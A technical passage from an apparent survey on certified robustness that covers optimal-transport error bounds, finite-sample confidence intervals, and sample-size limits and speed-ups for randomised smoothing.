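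The paper compares this with two robust methods. Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball around the source. Its bound replaces W₁ with the distance from Q to the nearest distribution in the ball, but adds a penalty that grows with the radius. *Robust satisficing* sets an acceptable loss τ and finds the model with the smallest k such that its loss under every Q is at most τ + k·W₁(P, Q). A row of the table for the four-outcome classifier can be read in the same way, with τ = 0.20 and k = 1/2. The bound for robust satisficing replaces L with k and adds a penalty that grows with τ.

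With n samples, the statistical error in these bounds shrinks as n^(−1/2). The distance between a sample and the distribution it was drawn from shrinks only as n^(−1/d) in d dimensions, which is too slow to be useful for images. Li and colleagues find that the ball is better when the analyst knows the size of the shift but not its direction, and that satisficing can be better when the direction is known but the size is badly underestimated. Their comparison uses upper bounds and simulated inventory problems. The bounds apply to excess loss, so they do not certify the error of a particular classifier.

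### Lower bounds that hold for every classifier

Optimal transport can also show that a task is too hard for any classifier by giving a *lower* bound on error. This bound depends only on the data, whereas a certificate is an upper bound on one classifier's error.

Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, considers two equally common classes and an attacker who can move each input by up to ε. A plan pairs the inputs of one class with those of the other, and costs 1 for each pair that is more than ε apart and 0 for the rest. If T is the lowest average cost, every classifier has an error under attack of at least

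½(1 − T).

When ε = 0, T is the total variation between the classes, and the formula gives the lowest error any classifier can have without an attack.

Suppose the columns for P and Q in the four-outcome example describe the inputs of two classes instead of a source and a target. Their total variation is 0.4, so no classifier has an error below 0.30. If an attacker can move each input by one step, the best transport plan leaves 0.1 of the probability unmatched, and the lower bound rises to 0.45. The true minimum is 0.50, no better than guessing, because the attacker can also move inputs of kinds 1 and 3 to kind 2, where no classifier can tell them apart.

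Many other impossibility results assume that a classifier makes some errors even when it is not attacked. For certain kinds of high-dimensional data, if there are any such errors, most inputs lie close to one of them. Dohmatob's bound applies even to a classifier that makes no errors unless it is attacked.

A lower bound on the error of every classifier limits how low a valid certificate can be. If every classifier has an error of at least 0.45 under an attack, no valid method can certify a lower error against that attack, however many expectations the analyst measures. The lower bound cannot replace a certificate, because a particular classifier may do far worse than the best possible one.

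## From samples to valid bounds

Every average in these bounds is measured on a finite sample, so it may differ from the true value. If an analyst finds 100 errors in 1,000 inputs and enters 0.10 into the linear programme, the result is not a certificate, because the true source error could easily be above 0.10.

### Widening the constraints

To get a valid bound, the analyst replaces each sample average with a *confidence interval*, a range that contains the true average with a stated probability, and allows the optimisation to use any value in that range. If every interval contains its true average, the real φ satisfies all the widened constraints and the bound holds. The probability that at least one interval misses its true average is at most the sum of the intervals' failure probabilities (the *union bound*). An analyst who accepts a total failure probability of δ can therefore give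 each of k intervals a failure probability of δ/k.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest interval. For n independent values between 0 and 1, the true average exceeds the sample average by more than

√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

with probability at most δ. With 1,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, this allowance is 0.039, so the upper limit on the source error is 0.139. In the four-outcome example, the extra 0.039 falls on outcome 3, which has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The bound rises from 0.40 to 0.40 + 1.5 × 0.039 = 0.46.

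The factor of 1.5 is the dual multiplier, the rate at which the bound grows with the measured error. With several averages, the total allowance is the sum of each interval's width times the absolute value of its multiplier, so precision matters most for the averages with large multipliers. If the multipliers are 2 and −1, as in the earlier example with a uniform test, the best split of a fixed number of test inputs assigns about 61 per cent to the average with multiplier 2.

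Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose limit when errors are rare. The *Clopper-Pearson* interval uses the exact binomial distribution instead. Its upper limit is the largest error rate at which the probability of 100 or fewer errors in 1,000 is at least 5 per cent. That limit is 0.117, which gives a worst-case bound of 0.43 on the error under shift.

### When another average is worth measuring

An extra constraint can only tighten the bound if the averages are exact. With estimated averages, it also adds an error that the analyst has to cover. Suppose the measured errors are 0.10 under P and 0.15 under the uniform distribution U. With Hoeffding intervals and a total risk of 0.05, the bounds on the target error are:

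| Inputs per test | P only | U only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.458 | 0.302 | 0.309 |
| 10,000 | 0.418 | 0.260 | 0.241 |
| 100,000 | 0.406 | 0.246 | 0.213 |
| Unlimited | 0.400 | 0.240 | 0.200 |

With 1,000 inputs per test, using both averages is slightly worse than using U alone. The worst classifier for U errs on 77 per cent of kind 4 and has a source error of 0.077. The test on P shows only that the source error is at least 0.057, so it does not rule this classifier out, and dividing the risk between two intervals widens the one for U. The second average starts to help at about 2,800 inputs per test. The analyst has to choose which averages to use before seeing the results, or else divide the risk further to cover the choice.

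The union bound itself costs little, because the number of intervals enters only through a logarithm. Mazuelas and colleagues rely on this for minimax risk classifiers, which may use thousands of averages. Their *confidence vector* lists the allowance for each one. For m averages of features with values between −1 and 1, each allowance can be

√(2 ln(2m/δ)/n).

With 10,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the allowance for sampling error is 0.030 for 2 averages and 0.048 for 2,000. A version that uses each feature's sample variance reduces the allowance for 2,000 averages to 0.015 if the variance is 0.01. Both formulas require the analyst to choose the features before seeing the data. Otherwise the intervals must cover every feature the analyst might have chosen, and the paper gives a wider allowance for that case.

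Training minimises a bound that includes a sum over the features, in which each feature's allowance for estimation error is multiplied by the size of its coefficient. Training therefore tends to give a poorly estimated feature a small or zero coefficient. Mazuelas and colleagues prove that, if the intervals contain the true averages, the classifier's error exceeds the best bound available from exact averages by at most twice this sum, computed with the coefficients that give that best bound.

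Allowances wide enough to be valid for every distribution are usually much larger than the actual errors, and training with them can produce a worse classifier. The paper's solution is to train with narrow allowances rⱼ and then certify with valid ones, r̄ⱼ. If V is the bound from training and cⱼ are the coefficients, the certificate is

V + Σ (r̄ⱼ − rⱼ)|cⱼ|.

### Estimating a mean and a variance

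The Hellinger certificate needs two estimates, the mean loss and its variance. Weber and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality for the mean and a result by Maurer and Pontil for the variance, each with a risk of δ/2. For a loss between 0 and M with sample standard deviation S, the true standard deviation is at most

S + M√(2 ln(2/δ)/(n − 1)).

With 100 errors in 1,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, the upper limits are 0.143 for the mean and 0.386 for the standard deviation. At the example's distance, H² = 0.110, using these limits in the population bound raises it from 0.51 to 0.60. The largest radius for which the formula applies falls from 0.83 to 0.77.

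Part of this increase is avoidable. A 0/1 loss with a mean of at most 0.143 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.35, so an interval for the mean is enough. With a Clopper-Pearson limit for the mean, the bound is 0.54. Graded losses still need a separate interval for the standard deviation.

The paper's finite-sample formula appears to omit part of the allowance for sampling error in the mean. At a radius of 0 it reduces to the sample mean, which cannot be a 99 per cent upper limit on the true mean. Substituting the two limits into the population bound, as above, restores the missing term. For the 2,000 Yelp reviews in the paper's experiments, that term is at most 0.036.

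### Estimating the length of a gradient

The regression certificate of Zhang and Frank needs only the length of the gradient, not its d coordinates. For Gaussian noise e, the gradient is the average of e·f(x + e) divided by σ². Its squared length is therefore the average, over two independent noise draws e and e′, of

f(x + e) · f(x + e′) · (e·e′)/σ⁴,

where e·e′ is the inner product. Averaging this over all pairs of different samples gives an unbiased estimate, known as a U-statistic.

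Leaving out the pairs that match a sample with itself prevents an upward bias. If the analyst instead averaged the vectors and squared the length of the result, the random errors in all d coordinates would add up and inflate the estimate by roughly d/n times the average of f², divided by σ². With 10,000 samples, d/n is 0.08 for an MNIST digit and 15 for a 224 by 224 colour image. When the gradient is small, the U-statistic's random error grows only with √d/n.

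Zhang and Frank split the failure probability equally between the variance and the gradient length. Their intervals are only approximate because they assume normally distributed estimates, but they report that the approximation is very accurate from about 10,000 samples. A strict interval for the variance exists when the output has a limited range, but it can be too wide to use. On Zhang and Frank's age-estimation task, with 5,000 samples and outputs between 0 and 116, Maurer and Pontil's allowance would add about four years to the standard deviation, while the tolerance is only six years.

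### The ceiling on certified radii

In randomised smoothing, the analyst estimates p, the share of noisy copies of an input that the classifier assigns to the predicted class. Cohen and colleagues guess the class from one sample of copies and estimate p from another, because the most frequent class in a sample tends to be over-represented in it. They then compute a Clopper-Pearson lower limit for p. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) uses the same method to protect perceptual hashes, which are short codes for recognising altered copies of an image.

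If all n copies get the same class, the lower limit is α^(1/n), where α is the allowed failure probability. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, the limit is 0.99993. The certified radius is then 3.8σ, even if the classifier gives the same answer everywhere and its true radius is infinite.

| Noisy copies, all of one class | Largest certifiable radius |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
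| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

Cohen and colleagues say that a radius of 4σ takes about 100,000 copies, but the exact figure is 218,000. Their summary of ImageNet results also probably contains a misprint. It lists σ = 0.50 as the best noise level for a radius of 2.0, but with their usual settings, no image can have a certified radius above 1.91 at that noise level.

The ceiling rises slowly because the dual multiplier at the edge of the certified region grows from 2.3 for p = 0.9 to 118 for p = 0.999. A tiny uncertainty in a large share therefore has a big effect. The choice of interval matters for the same reason. With Hoeffding's inequality, 100,000 unanimous copies would certify only 2.52σ.

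Each image's certificate has a separate 0.1 per cent risk of being wrong. For all 500 ImageNet certificates to hold at once with 99.9 per cent probability, the analyst would divide α by 500. This lowers the ceiling on the certified radius only from 3.81σ to 3.65σ.

### Sharper intervals and fewer samples

The Clopper-Pearson interval is slightly wider than necessary because a count can take only n + 1 values. In *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, Voráček (2024) removes the excess width by using a random number W between 0 and 1 to interpolate between neighbouring limits. He proves that the resulting interval is the best possible for a binomial count. When all copies agree, the lower limit becomes (α/W)^(1/n), which for W = 0.5 raises the ceiling on the radius from 3.81σ to 3.84σ. Because W is random, two analysts with identical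 data can report different radii, and an analyst who redraws W until the radius looks good loses the guarantee.

Voráček's other proposal saves far more computation. To decide whether a prediction is safe at a given radius r, the analyst only has to know whether p is above Φ(r/σ), and a few copies are often enough to tell. But if the analyst checks an ordinary interval repeatedly, each check is another chance for it to miss p. A *confidence sequence* avoids this problem because it is a series of intervals that all hold at once with probability 1 − α. One construction checks after 2, 4, 8 and so on copies, and gives the kth check a risk of α/(k(k + 1)), so that the risks add up to α. If p is 0.9 and the radius is 0.5σ, 256 copies are almost always enough. Cases where p is close to the threshold still need many copies.

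Confidence sequences can also be built from betting. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against a proposed value of the average, at odds that would be fair if that value were correct. If it is correct, the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so the analyst can reject any value for which the wealth reaches 1/α. For graded outputs, *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) stresses the importance of tight confidence intervals and leaves tighter confidence sequences to future work. It reports improved estimates of certified radii on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

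With many classes, a certificate that uses the runner-up's share has to cover every class that could be the runner-up. Dividing α among ImageNet's 1,000 classes is wasteful because most almost never appear. Delattre and colleagues use an interval that typically corrects for only three to five classes, without extra computation. With their 10,000 copies and α = 0.001, the upper limit for a class that never appears would fall from 0.0014 with 1,000 classes to 0.0009 with five, which would add about 0.07σ to the radius.

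*RRISE* describes other ways to save samples, such as giving easy inputs smaller budgets and reusing results from closely related classifiers. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation that passes the noise through a linear approximation of the network. It reports nearly tenfold faster certification. With Laplace noise, it also reports a certified accuracy of 76.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ₁ radius of 3.0, compared with at most 10.2 per cent for the earlier Laplace certificates it considers. The usual radius formula is already tight for a given vote share, so a gain this large needs independent checking. If the approximation overstates the real network's vote share, the certificate can be false.

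Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, save computation by weakening the guarantee. They approve a prediction using a quick proxy, such as whether the network's confidence on one noisy copy of the image exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold by comparing the proxy with the full certificate on a small set of clean images. An attack can raise the proxy's rate of false approvals, but the Neyman-Pearson formula limits the increase. For noise of σ = 0.5 and perturbations up to 0.14, a rate of 2.7 per cent without an attack can rise to at most 5 per cent under one.

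On ImageNet, the proxy certified 56 per cent of images, compared with 70 per cent for ordinary smoothing with 2,000 copies. Certification took one pass through the network and choosing the label took 50, so the whole process was 39 times faster. Running the full certificate whenever the proxy failed to certify an image raised the share certified to 72 per cent but reduced the speed-up to 2.4 times.

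The 5 per cent limit applies on average over future inputs and is not guaranteed for any particular image, class or group of people. It also holds only if clean future inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration images, so it does not cover a shift from P to Q.

### Errors that more data cannot remove

Sampling error shrinks as 1/√n, so a hundred times as many test inputs make an interval ten times narrower. This holds only if the inputs are independent. Suppose the 1,000 inputs are scans of 50 patients, 20 each, and the classifier is either right on all of a patient's scans or wrong on all of them. The test then contains only 50 independent results, and more scans of the same patients would not add any. Hoeffding's upper limit rises to 0.273, and the bound on the target error rises from 0.46 to 0.66.

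Data from Q can test some assumptions about its support. If none of 1,000 independent records from Q is of a kind absent from P, such kinds have a total probability of at most 0.003 under Q, with 95 per cent confidence. The analyst can add 0.003 to the bound to cover them. This works for a few recognisable kinds of patient but not for images, because almost every image is new. It is also impossible when Q is next year's population, because no records from it exist yet.

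No amount of data from P can show how far Q will be from P. Suppose the classifier in the example misclassifies every input of kind 4 and no others, and the analyst assumes a Hellinger distance of at most 0.1 when the true distance is 0.33. The certified error is 0.25 after 1,000 test inputs and approaches 0.20 as the test set grows, while the true target error is 0.40.
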